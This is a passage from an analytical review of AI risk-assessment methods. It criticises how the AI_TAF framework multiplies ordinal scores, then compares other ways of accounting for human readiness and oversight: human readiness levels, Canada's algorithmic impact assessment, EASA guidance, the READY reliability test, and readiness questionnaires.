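The scoring particularly underrates rare threats with severe effects. A threat that occurs once every ten years, has the maximum impact and faces no controls scores 1 × 5 × 5 = 25, the lowest Medium score. The adjustment for a Medium-level team then lowers the rating to Low, even though such a team has significant gaps. If the organisation had just one of ten controls in place, the score would be 20, which is Low even before the team adjustment.

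A threat that occurs once every five years can't score above 50, so it can't be rated higher than Medium before adjustment. Of the 25 combinations with the maximum impact, 17 end up Low after adjustment for a Medium team. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that takes orders, but with the hospital's scan reader, a failure affecting every diagnosis could rank with minor faults because it had happened only once in a decade.

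The top of the frequency scale has the opposite problem. A threat that occurs twice a year scores 5, and so does one that occurs every hour. People can try to manipulate a public chatbot many times a day, but this gets the same frequency score as two attempts a year.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Critics of risk scoring identified most of these problems long before *AI_TAF*. They mainly criticise the risk matrix, a table in which an assessor uses a hazard's frequency and severity to look up its risk level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also found that organisations cannot allocate resources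 effectively from the categories alone, and that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

*AI_TAF* multiplies three scores where a matrix usually combines two, so Cox's 10% figure does not carry over directly. The underlying problem still applies, because the scores come from ordinal scales, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that such scales allow ranking but not addition or multiplication. Replacing "high" and "moderate" with 3 and 2 makes multiplying them look reasonable, but the scale is still ordinal.

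The frequency scale in *AI_TAF* shows what can go wrong. Consider two threats against which an organisation has no controls:

- The first occurs twice a year with an impact of 2. It scores 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, a Medium risk.
- The second occurs once every two years with an impact of 4. It scores 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, a High risk.

Over ten years, the first threat occurs 20 times and the second 5 times. If an impact of 4 is twice as bad as an impact of 2, as the multiplication implies, the first threat does twice as much total harm (20 × 2 = 40, against 5 × 4 = 20). The formula ranks it lower because it occurs four times as often as the second threat, but its likelihood score is only 5 against 3. The ranking would be right if an impact of 4 were more than four times as bad as an impact of 2, but the framework does not specify how much worse each level is.

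Krisper describes a similar reversal under a US military standard, originally from work by Cox and colleagues. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the 10-pound leak ranks as the higher risk, even though the one-ounce leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Krisper also criticises failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies ratings for factors such as a fault's severity and how easily people can detect it. The objection is that better detection can greatly reduce the final number while the hazard stays the same. This is relevant to tAIP, which lowers the rating without changing the system. The hospital example showed that detection can reduce risk, so the objection goes too far if it means that detection never does. However, a team score is only indirect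 evidence that anyone will notice a fault.

#### How often the rankings go wrong

Cox's most serious charge is that matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance. This can happen when more severe hazards are rarer. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75, and count as high above 0.5. A hazard with 0.375 for both is rated Low because neither value is high, and its risk, frequency times severity, is about 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.10 is rated Medium because its severity is high, but its risk is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every Medium hazard is a smaller risk than every Low one.

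Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether this happens with real hazards. They expected the pattern to be common because organisations have usually reduced the frequency of their most serious hazards. They tested this on twelve infections transmitted by blood transfusion in Canada, using frequency data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer (a rank correlation of −0.81).

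The matrix nevertheless ordered the real infections sensibly, in that every Medium risk was larger than every Low one. Its weakness was poor resolution, since the largest Low risk was 1,000 times the smallest. The researchers found a reversal, where a smaller risk is rated above a larger one, only by generating extra hazards that followed the same statistical pattern. Two of these had estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50 and were rated Medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated Low.

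The test was not demanding, because it covered only one set of hazards and none of the real ones reached the High category. The severity values were also the researchers' own judgements. Still, the result suggests that reversals can happen but are not routine. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. The shop's rule is poor by that standard, because the shop uses the final level alone to decide what to treat.

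### How far the developers' answers go

*AI_TAF* anticipates some of this criticism by stating that the score only ranks risks. That doesn't address the problem with the two threats above, because their ranking may itself be wrong.

The paper's advice to report the three component scores alongside the total helps more. A manager who sees *T* = 1, *V* = 5 and *I* = 5 can recognise a rare disaster with no protection against it and decide to act, whatever the total. But someone has to check the scores behind the risk level, and the worked example gives the shop no reason to do so.

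The developers allow stricter scales for critical systems, which can correct the treatment of rare disasters. If the assessor raised the frequency score of a once-a-decade threat to 4, such a threat with maximum impact and no controls would score 100 instead of 25, and even a Medium team would only lower it to High. However, the developers give a stricter value only for the top of the frequency scale, so assessors have to set the other values themselves.

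Tsalapati and colleagues also used the journalism tool's low criticality to limit its threat scores, reasoning that it made targeted attacks improbable. This is plausible for attackers who choose valuable targets, but it makes less sense for accidents, whose likelihood doesn't depend on how important the system is.

Critics such as Krisper would replace the scales altogether. An assessor would estimate a range for each quantity, such as two to ten incidents a year at €500 to €5,000 each, and simulate many years to see how large the losses might be. This would remove the arithmetic problem and show the uncertainty, but it would not supply the missing evidence. Tsalapati and colleagues found few records of incidents with tools like theirs, and a range based on guesswork could be as misleading as a score. Nobody yet has a sound basis for estimating how much harm a more mature team prevents.

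Scores are therefore still used. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing the security of AI agents, also turns expert judgement into ratings on structured scales, on the grounds that decision-makers can understand them and use them to compare risks. It allows fully quantitative methods as well.

A framework can also keep its scales without multiplying them or moving risks up and down by fixed steps. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, limits the credit a car can earn for driver assistance according to how well it keeps the driver engaged. A similar rule for *AI_TAF* might let a mature team lower a risk only where the team can intervene, and only if basic technical controls are in place. Under that rule, the shop's administrator could not have lowered the risk of manipulation, because the shop has no controls against it.

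## Other ways to build people into a staged assessment

AI_TAF builds the team's maturity into the risk rating, so a good team score can hide a missing control. Other designs assess people and technology separately until a later stage, or test them together. The designs differ most when the technology is good but the people are not ready, as in the hospital whose clinicians cannot tell when the scan reader is wrong.

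If the scan reader's technical risks were all Low, AI_TAF would raise them to Medium for a team at the lowest level. A hospital that used the online shop's rule would still accept them, so the clinicians' lack of readiness would change the rating but not what the hospital does.

### A second scale beside technology readiness

Engineers use technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale that began at NASA, to describe how mature a technology is. The scale covers only whether the technology works, so a product can reach the top even if people struggle to use it. Human readiness levels (HRLs) are the matching scale for how ready a technology is for people to use safely. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published them in 2021 as an American national standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) reports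 that the US Department of Defense was adopting the standard in 2025.

The table's TRL column follows slides by Judi See (2020) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The HRL column follows the 2021 standard, as Yalim and Handley reproduce it.

| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Researchers have observed the relevant human characteristics, performance and behaviour |
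| 2 | The concept and its application exist on paper | Human-centred concepts and guidelines exist |
| 3 | Analysis or experiments support the concept | The team has set requirements for supporting human performance |
| 4 | Key elements work in the laboratory | The team has modelled the design, compared options and tested parts of the task |
| 5 | Key elements work in relevant environments | Prototype evaluations in simulations of parts of the real work have informed the design |
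| 6 | A representative version works in relevant environments | The design for users is mature and works in a realistic simulation or the actual setting |
| 7 | The final development version works in its operational environment | Representative users have tested the design in its operational environment |
| 8 | The actual product has passed its tests | Representative users have tested the finished product in real operations, and it has approval |
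| 9 | The product is in use | People use it successfully in all intended conditions, and someone monitors how they and the system perform |

To pass a level, a project team answers a set of questions and provides evidence. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, describes a 2020 draft with 74 yes/no questions across the nine levels. One question at level 1 is whether the team has identified the key characteristics of potential users. The evidence has to become more realistic as the project advances. At level 4, users can try parts of a task on a quick prototype. Level 6 requires a working prototype and a wide range of scenarios, and level 7 requires users to try the final development version in the setting where people will work with it.

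Suppose the maker of the scan reader has tested the finished software on stored scans from many hospitals, but has only tried a prototype of its screen with clinicians in a simulation. The tool could be at TRL 8 and HRL 5. The gap shows a manager that the tool still needs to be tested with ordinary clinicians in a working hospital, but not how many errors those clinicians would miss. Both scales are ordinal, so a gap of three levels doesn't mean three times the danger of a gap of one.

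Salazar and colleagues point out that a technically mature product may be much less ready for deployment than its TRL suggests if people cannot use it effectively. Scoring HRL separately makes this gap visible, because a high TRL cannot offset a low HRL. The scale is meant to inform managers' decisions, so they can still launch a product despite the gap.

The HRL also describes a product and its *representative* users. A tool that reads scans could rightly be rated HRL 8 after careful trials and still be used by a temporary night-shift doctor who has never seen it. Monitoring at level 9 might reveal the problem, but only after patients have been exposed to it.

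#### Whether raters agree

See describes HRLs as leading indicators, which should reveal problems before people make errors with a product in use. For that to work, different assessors need to reach similar ratings. The working group that developed the scale ran a small test of this. Each member read about a past project with a known human factors problem and picked the first HRL question that would have detected it. The group then compared the answers with an expert's choice, using an index from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

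Salazar and colleagues explain the method but report no value for the index. Even a high value would have been limited evidence, because the raters all knew human factors, whereas a typical project team may not include a specialist. The raters also knew that the scenario contained a problem. Finding the question that would have exposed a known fault is easier than deciding whether a live project, whose faults are still unknown, has passed level 5.

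The group's other checks have a similar weakness. The group compared the scale with four existing human factors standards and found substantial overlap. This suggests that the scale includes what specialists consider important, but not that products with higher HRLs cause fewer errors. There is better evidence that such a scale is needed. A study at Sandia found that product development there tended to neglect the human side, with little or no input from human factors professionals.

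#### Applying the scale to AI

Yalim and Handley adapted HRLs for systems that contain AI. At each level, a project must meet two sets of exit criteria, one technical and one social. They illustrate this with a machine learning model that helps maintenance staff decide which repairs to do first:

- **Level 1.** The team identifies the maintenance records that the model will need. It also studies the engineers and managers who will use the model, including how they interpret records and how well they handle AI tools.
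- **Level 5.** The team checks that the model's output agrees with expert judgement on a sample of records. Staff use that output to prioritise work in a simulation.
- **Level 7.** The team measures the model's accuracy and its false positives and negatives on live work orders. Staff use the complete system in situations from routine maintenance to emergencies.
- **Level 9.** The team keeps monitoring the system and audits it for bias, privacy and fairness.

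A model that performs well at level 5 therefore could not advance until staff had tried to work with it. This addresses the problem of unready people more clearly than AI_TAF does, because better accuracy cannot make up for a missing user test. But the criteria include no pass mark. A team could run the level 7 exercise, find that staff miss most of the model's errors, and have no agreed threshold for deciding whether to stop.

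Yalim and Handley acknowledge that criteria such as "appropriate interpretability" and "trust calibration" have no standard objective measures, which makes consistent assessment difficult. The maintenance example describes what a team should do at each level but reports no results from staff who did it. Yalim and Handley say that strong evidence of benefits, such as fewer human errors, is still needed.

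Ratings also go out of date faster for AI. Retraining a model may change its behaviour in ways users don't expect, so Yalim and Handley would repeat the assessment after every significant update. It is unclear what counts as significant for a model that learns continuously. They also warn that operators may become complacent once a system is mature, and that the checks might miss this. A good record at level 9 could then be one reason people stop checking the output. They think the scale may need a fundamental rethink for generative AI, whose output is unpredictable.

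### Duties that grow with a system's impact

Canadian federal departments score how much an automated system could affect people, not how ready their staff are, and the result determines the training, human involvement and approval they must arrange. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules cover systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit.

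The scoring tool is a mandatory questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the final results. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, the questionnaire has two parts:

- 65 questions about risk produce the *raw impact score*, with a maximum of 169. Up to 55 points are for the data and 52 for the possible impact on people. The other 62 cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.
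- 41 questions about safeguards produce the *mitigation score*, with a maximum of 77. They cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and 76% or more is Level IV.

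#### A worked example

Suppose a department builds a system that recommends whether to refuse a benefit. It scores 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 6 for the decision, 27 for impact and 27 for data. The raw impact score is 90, which is 53% of 169 and falls in Level III.

The department's safeguards earn 61 of the 77 mitigation points. That is 79%, just below the threshold, so the system stays at Level III. If the department earned one more point, perhaps for a privacy measure, it would reach 81% and could deduct 15% from the raw score:

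90 × 0.85 = 76.5, which is 45% of 169, or Level II.

The extra point matters a great deal because the duties differ most between Levels II and III. The next table gives the 2023 duties, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the proposed changes, from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

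| Duty | Levels I and II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 2023 | I: none. II: documentation on the system | III: documentation and courses. IV: documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
| Training, proposed | Basic training for each role | Recurring training for each role, including technical aspects |
| Human involvement, 2023 | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A human makes the final decision, with specific points for human intervention before it |
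| Human involvement, proposed | As in 2023, but humans help with quality assurance and can override decisions | A human makes the final decision and reviews the output for accuracy and appropriateness |
| Approval, 2023 | None | III: the department's deputy head. IV: the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |
| Approval, proposed | An assistant deputy minister | As in 2023 |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring (the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*). Section numbers on the current assessment page do not match the 2024 proposal, so the adopted text is not identical to it. The proposed rows show the direction of the reform but may differ from the rules in force.

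Under either version in the table, that one mitigation point would remove the requirement for a human to decide each case. The department would earn the point for a safeguard that may be unrelated to whether its staff could spot a wrong recommendation.

The 15% deduction can move a system from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is below about 59%, and a system with a raw score of 90% or more stays at Level IV whatever its safeguards. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but for risks it means that a department that knows less about its system may get a lower impact score.

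#### What the duties do for unready staff

After a system is assigned a level, the training and human involvement the directive requires do not lower it. A department therefore cannot use a well-trained team to make a high-impact system look harmless, as the shop in the AI_TAF example could.

If the technology is good but the staff are not ready, a Level III system stays at Level III and the department must train the staff. This sets a firm minimum of effort, but neither version in the table requires staff to show that they can catch the system's errors. At Level IV, the 2023 text required proof only that staff had completed their training, and the 2024 proposal left that requirement out.

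A human final decision may therefore add little. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, distinguishes effective oversight from oversight that is merely a formality. It describes effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). A benefits officer who confirms every recommendation would meet the requirement for a human final decision, but would not provide effective oversight in this sense.

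One change in the 2024 proposal would require departments to document the cases in which staff override the system, along with complaints and unexpected impacts, and to use these records to correct problems. If a department also established which overrides were right, it could start to estimate how many correct answers its staff reject. To find the errors that staff accept, it would also need to check a sample of the cases they did not override.

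### Human factors as a condition of approval

Aviation regulators decide whether equipment is safe before airlines may use it, so they can make human factors part of that decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out how this could work for AI in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It has four building blocks:

- **Trustworthiness analysis.** The applicant describes the system and its intended use, and assesses its safety, security and ethical aspects. The ethical part draws on the ALTAI checklist.
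- **AI assurance.** The applicant shows that the training data, the learning process and the resulting model are sound, and that engineers can explain the model's behaviour well enough.
- **Human factors.** The applicant shows that users get explanations they can act on, that people and the system share tasks sensibly, and that the design helps people deal with errors and failures.
- **Safety risk mitigation.** The applicant adds protection against risks that remain because nobody can fully explain the model.

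How much an applicant must show depends partly on the AI's role. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, either by presenting information (1A) or by supporting decisions (1B). Level 2 is human-AI teaming. In *cooperation* (2A), the AI carries out tasks towards a goal the person has set. In *collaboration* (2B), the two work towards a shared goal, share an understanding of the situation and can adjust who does what. The 2024 paper did not cover Level 3, which is advanced automation with little or no human supervision.

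These levels describe how people and the AI divide the work. Unlike HRLs, they don't rank systems, so a system at 2B is not better or more mature than one at 1B. For example, software might suggest a diversion airport to a pilot. If the pilot reads the suggestion and flies there, the applicant mainly has to show that the pilot can understand and question it. If the software can also work out a new plan with the pilot as the weather changes, the applicant has to show that the pilot and the software each keep track of what the other is doing.

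A lack of human readiness counts for more in EASA's approach than in the other designs that rely on documents. An applicant with an excellent model but a confusing display would lack part of its case for approval, and higher accuracy could not make up for it. The approval still concerns the design and its intended users, while aviation deals with the competence of each pilot and air traffic controller separately, through licences, training and regular checks. Few other users of AI have a comparable system, so an industry that copied only EASA's building blocks would leave out much of what makes aviation safe.

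EASA is still turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which covers Levels 1 and 2 and is meant to align aviation with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Consultation ran until February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA adopts final texts, applicants can use the human factors objectives as guidance, but the objectives are not a general legal requirement.

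### Testing people and AI together

READY estimates how often the person and the AI reach the right result together, whereas the designs so far examine documents, training or user tests. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues designed it for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use tools (*READY or Not*, 2026). Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

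An organisation first sets a target, such as the right result in 76% of cases. The assessment then has three phases:

1. **Run the agent.** It works on a set of representative cases without help, and the assessor records which results are right.
2. **Choose an oversight rule.** Using half the cases, the assessor looks for the cheapest rule that meets the target. A simple rule is to accept the agent's answer if its stated confidence is above a threshold and send the case to a person otherwise.
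3. **Test the rule.** The assessor freezes the rule and applies it to the other half. The arrangement *qualifies* only if the evidence is strong enough to support the target on these new cases.

The second half of the cases matters because a rule can fit the first half by luck. If the assessor changes the rule after seeing the second-half results, the revised rule needs another test on unused cases.

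For a rule based on confidence, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

where *s* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is how often those answers are right, and *h* is how often the human reviewers reach the right result in the cases they receive. The formula treats the reviewers' skill as part of the system's performance. If each review costs the same, the cheapest rule is the one that sends the fewest cases to people.

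#### The clinical test

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 questions about patient records. In one type of case, the agent had to decide whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or say that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous, and it had to state its confidence. The researchers ran 16 AI systems on every case, then used 375 to choose each system's threshold and the other 375 to test it.

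They assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of the cases that the rule sent to a person, and did not have clinicians review those cases. The table shows six of the systems at the 76% target. The last column gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify with the same threshold.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | 95% lower bound | Reviewer success needed |
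|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Does not qualify |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

(The accuracy figures come from the first half of the cases and the others from the second half.)

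Whether a system qualifies depends on its lower bound, which allows for the chance that the agent did unusually well on the 375 test cases. GLM-5.2 fails because its lower bound is well below 76%, although its estimate is just above. The other 15 systems qualified, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only by sending every case to a person, which Chatrath and colleagues do not count as a real deployment.

A model's accuracy score may not show how much human review it needs. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its stated confidence is a worse guide to whether its answers are right. Given a right answer and a wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). Sonnet 5 therefore sends people a larger proportion of the cases where they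 are needed.

This partly addresses the hospital's problem of rare errors. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, it was right in only about 46% of the cases sent for review. A reviewer who finds errors in about half the cases has more reason to stay alert than the clinician with the scan reader, who finds an error in one case in twenty. But nobody checks the accepted answers, and about 16% of those were wrong.

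#### What happens if the reviewers are not ready

The weakest part of the result is the assumption that reviewers succeed 90% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues state that every qualification depends on this assumption, and the confidence level covers only the agent's measured performance. They also note that reviewers may do worse than usual because the rule deliberately gives them unusual cases, which may be harder.

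The last column shows that if reviewers were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, 12 of the 16 systems would still qualify with the same thresholds. At 70%, only Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 would. Automation bias could erase the whole benefit of review. If reviewers accepted whatever the agent said, the arrangement would be no more accurate than the agent alone, and none of the systems was above 76% on its own.

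READY therefore deals most directly with the case where the technology is good but the people are not ready. The organisation can measure its own reviewers' success rate, put it into the formula and see whether the arrangement still meets the target. If it only assumes a success rate, it learns how good its reviewers would have to be, but not whether they are that good.

The test's 76% target was also modest. An arrangement that meets it may still be wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, which few hospitals would accept for diagnosis. Higher targets require much more human work. To reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to reviewers. No system could exceed 90%, because reviewers were assumed to be right only 90% of the time. The test also counted all errors equally, although READY allows an organisation to add a limit on severe ones.

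The figures apply only to the tested versions of the agents and to similar cases. The organisation has to run the test again if an agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes significantly, but it can recalculate from the existing results if only the assumption about reviewers changes. For example, a hospital that replaced experienced reviewers with new staff could recalculate in minutes if it had measured the new staff's performance.

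#### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has taken a less numerical approach to the same kind of system. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. Under the framework, organisations should limit in advance what an agent can do, make named people accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need. They should also decide when a person must approve an action, such as one that is hard to reverse, and check that this oversight stays effective despite automation bias. The framework sets no reliability target, but an organisation could use a test like READY's to find out whether its approval points work.

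### The designs compared

| Design | What it covers about people | If the technology is good and the people are not ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI_TAF | Maturity of the team that owns each part of the system | Each risk rises one level, but only if the team is at the lowest of five levels | Uses the same step for every risk, whether or not the team can affect it |
| Human readiness levels | Whether representative users have tested the product, and how realistically | The human score lags behind the technology score, and managers decide whether to wait | No published agreement figure from the 2020 rater test; does not cover the staff at a particular site |
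| Canada's impact assessment | Training, human involvement and approval required at each impact level | The level stays the same, and the department must still carry out its duties | Records training without testing whether staff catch errors |
| EASA's guidance | Whether the design meets human factors objectives for its intended users | The applicant lacks part of its case for approval | Depends on aviation's separate licensing and training; rules were still at the proposal stage in early 2026 |
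| READY | How often reviewers reach the right result | Estimated reliability falls, and the arrangement may not qualify | The clinical test assumed the reviewers' success rate |

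## Questionnaires and surveys of readiness

READY's clinical test assumed how good its human reviewers were, and AI_TAF needs a maturity score for every team. The easiest way to estimate either is to ask people. A questionnaire takes minutes and works for almost any job. However, a clinician who can't spot an AI's errors in reading scans may not know it and may report being ready.

### How trustSense scores a team

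TrustSense, the web questionnaire used for AI_TAF's team score, has versions for four groups. Three groups answer about themselves: technical teams that build and test AI, "domain users" such as clinicians who apply its output, and cybersecurity staff who defend it. Investigators complete the fourth version, which produces the optional attacker score.

The three team versions share twelve dimensions and have a thirteenth, technical proficiency, with different questions for each role. For domain users, it covers the ability to interpret output critically and recognise bias. Kioskli and colleagues weight all the dimensions equally, which they say keeps the method transparent and avoids subjective bias. The table groups the dimensions by subject.

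| Subject | Dimensions | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Following rules and principles | Responsibility and ethics; integrity; policy adherence; privacy and compliance | 31% |
| Attitude | Proactivity and threat awareness; motivation and commitment; openness to interventions | 23% |
| Coping with problems and change | Innovation and adaptability; resilience; problem-solving | 23% |
| Colleagues and resources | Collaboration and knowledge sharing; resource accessibility | 15% |
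| Skill in the role | Technical proficiency | 8% |

Technical proficiency, the skill that matters most when a clinician reads a scan, therefore makes up one-thirteenth of the score. If a hospital's radiologists scored 1 on technical proficiency and 5 on everything else, their average would be 61 ÷ 13, or about 4.7 out of 5. Training that raised their proficiency to 5 would add only 0.3 to that average.

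*AI_TAF* uses an assessor's weighted workshop ratings. An organisation that uses self-rating with equal weights instead could get a different tAIP for the same team.

#### From individual answers to an average

In a team of up to about eight people, the manager collects everyone's views, usually in a meeting, and submits one agreed set of answers. Members of larger teams answer separately through a shared link. Each person's browser calculates a score and sends only that number. The server adds it to a running total, increases the count of responses by one and discards the number. The assessor sees the total divided by the count. (The developers also report results by dimension from a pilot, so the server may in practice keep a separate total for each.)

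Anonymity may encourage people to admit weaknesses. The small-team version offers less of this benefit, because a junior doctor would have to admit a weakness in front of colleagues and the manager.

The average also hides differences between people. Suppose nine members of a hospital team score 4.2 and a temporary night-shift doctor scores 1.5. The team's average is 3.9, the same as if all ten had scored 3.9. The assessor cannot look up the spread because the server never stores it. The doctor's weakness may not even appear in the data, since several dimensions describe the team's collective practices and the doctor may never have received the link.

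The developers could fix part of this by having the server also count the responses that fall below a chosen level. The assessor would then know that someone on the team needs help without knowing who.

#### Ethical reflection as a rating

TrustSense has no separate dimension for ethical reflection. The closest is the responsibility and ethics dimension, which covers the team's adherence to ethical principles, standards and accountability. The motivation and commitment dimension also includes taking part in ethical reviews. Both measure reflection by how well the team follows a process.

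A hospital team could honestly give itself the top rating of 5 because it follows the ethics policy and attends every review, yet it might never have asked whether the scan reader makes more errors on patients who were rare in the training data. Even if the team had asked, the rating would not record the answer, which the assessor needs to judge the impact of a failure. To measure reflection, an assessor could instead give the team a realistic case and note which harms and conflicts of values it identifies.

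### What the developers tested

The developers first held workshops where people from healthcare, media, shipping and cybersecurity reviewed the questions for clarity, relevance and completeness. The developers then revised the wording, structure and scoring. *Charting Trustworthiness*, an earlier paper on the questionnaire, also describes a review by subject experts. Such reviews can show that the questions make sense and cover the subject.

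For the second stage, the developers invented personas with different levels of maturity and wrote scripts that filled in the questionnaire for them. More mature personas got higher scores and more advanced advice. The attacker version behaved similarly. The software rated nine of the ten attackers with very low inputs "insufficient" and the other "basic". It rated all ten attackers with moderate inputs "moderate".

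Testing the questionnaire with personas shows that the software computes what its designers intended. The test could have revealed a reversed scale, or advice attached to the wrong level. But the developers decided in advance that an experienced persona would give high answers, so its average score was bound to be high. A questionnaire on an unrelated subject could pass the same test. Finding out whether the score measures readiness requires comparing real people's scores with something else about them, such as how many errors they catch.

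Kioskli and colleagues say they chose scripts over interviews so that they would not have to collect personal data. They nevertheless call the tool "empirically validated", citing the scripted tests together with a small hospital pilot that relied on the teams' own ratings. They are more cautious about its limits:

- The questionnaires are static and rely on self-report, so people may give biased answers.
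- Statistical validation across sectors is incomplete.
- There has been too little time to link changes in maturity to outcomes such as fewer incidents or better audit findings.

All five authors work for trustilio, which owns the tool. They disclose this and declare no conflicts of interest. Their employment is a good reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

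### What validation would take

A useful readiness score first has to be reliable. People whose readiness hasn't changed should get roughly the same score if they take the questionnaire twice, and questions about the same quality should produce similar answers. Researchers often report the consistency between answers as Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency.

Researchers also need to check the factor structure, or which questions people tend to answer alike, because it can differ from the one they designed. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, wrote a 25-question test for schoolteachers around four dimensions of AI literacy. The answers supported only three dimensions, and the final version kept 18 questions. If trustSense's four dimensions about following rules measured a single quality, weighting them equally would count that quality four times.

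A score should also mean the same thing in different roles. AI_TAF applies one threshold to engineers and clinicians, which is fair only if a 3 represents similar readiness in both groups. Most importantly, the score should predict something outside the questionnaire, such as the share of planted errors that people catch, or later incidents.

TrustSense's privacy design makes it hard to validate the questionnaire. Checking consistency and factor structure requires each person's answer to each question, and testing prediction requires a link between scores and performance. The live system keeps neither, so the developers would need separate studies with participants who agree to share their answers. They do plan to test reliability and whether scores mean the same thing across roles and languages, run before-and-after pilots at several sites, and compare scores with incident logs.

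#### Scales with more evidence

*Medical artificial intelligence readiness scale for medical students (MAIRS-MS)* (Karaca, Çalışkan and Demir, 2021) presents one of the better-tested questionnaires for clinicians. People rate their agreement with 22 statements from 1 to 5. Eight statements concern knowledge, eight concern ability, three concern "vision" and three concern ethics. The vision statements include "I can explain the limitations of AI technology", and the ethics statements include one about using health data within legal and ethical norms.

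*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (2024) rates the evidence for the four-part structure and internal consistency of the medical artificial intelligence readiness scale as high, but the evidence that its questions cover the right content as limited. The structure held in the original Turkish sample and in a Persian version tested on 302 students (Rezazadeh, Ahmadipour and Salajegheh, *Psychometric evaluation of Persian version of medical artificial intelligence readiness scale*, 2023). The scale also worked similarly for men and women.

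Researchers have since used the questionnaire with working clinicians. Its alpha was 0.97 both among Chinese nurses (*Artificial intelligence readiness and its relationship with thriving at work*) and among paediatricians in Istanbul (*Assessing pediatricians’ readiness for artificial intelligence*). An alpha that high indicates very consistent answers, but it can also mean that many questions are nearly the same.

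Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because MAIRS-MS measures *perceived* readiness and an overconfident doctor can overrate themselves on all 22 statements. The total can also hide a gap, as in trustSense. A nurse who strongly disagreed with all three vision statements and strongly agreed with everything else would score 98 out of 110.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews newer instruments, some of which test people instead of asking them to rate themselves. The table compares three of these instruments with trustSense and MAIRS-MS.

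| Instrument | What people do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| trustSense | Answer questions about their team's maturity | Workshops on the questions, scripted personas, one pilot |
| MAIRS-MS | Rate their own readiness for medical AI | Structure confirmed in two countries, high consistency |
| Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale | Rate their own habits of checking and reflection | Six studies with 1,341 people; higher scorers judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with AI |
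| Generative AI Literacy Test (GLAT) | Answer 20 multiple-choice questions | 355 students; scores predicted performance on AI-supported tasks better than self-rated skill did |
| AICOS-S | Answer 12 test questions about AI | Norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults; scores agreed fairly well with another knowledge test |

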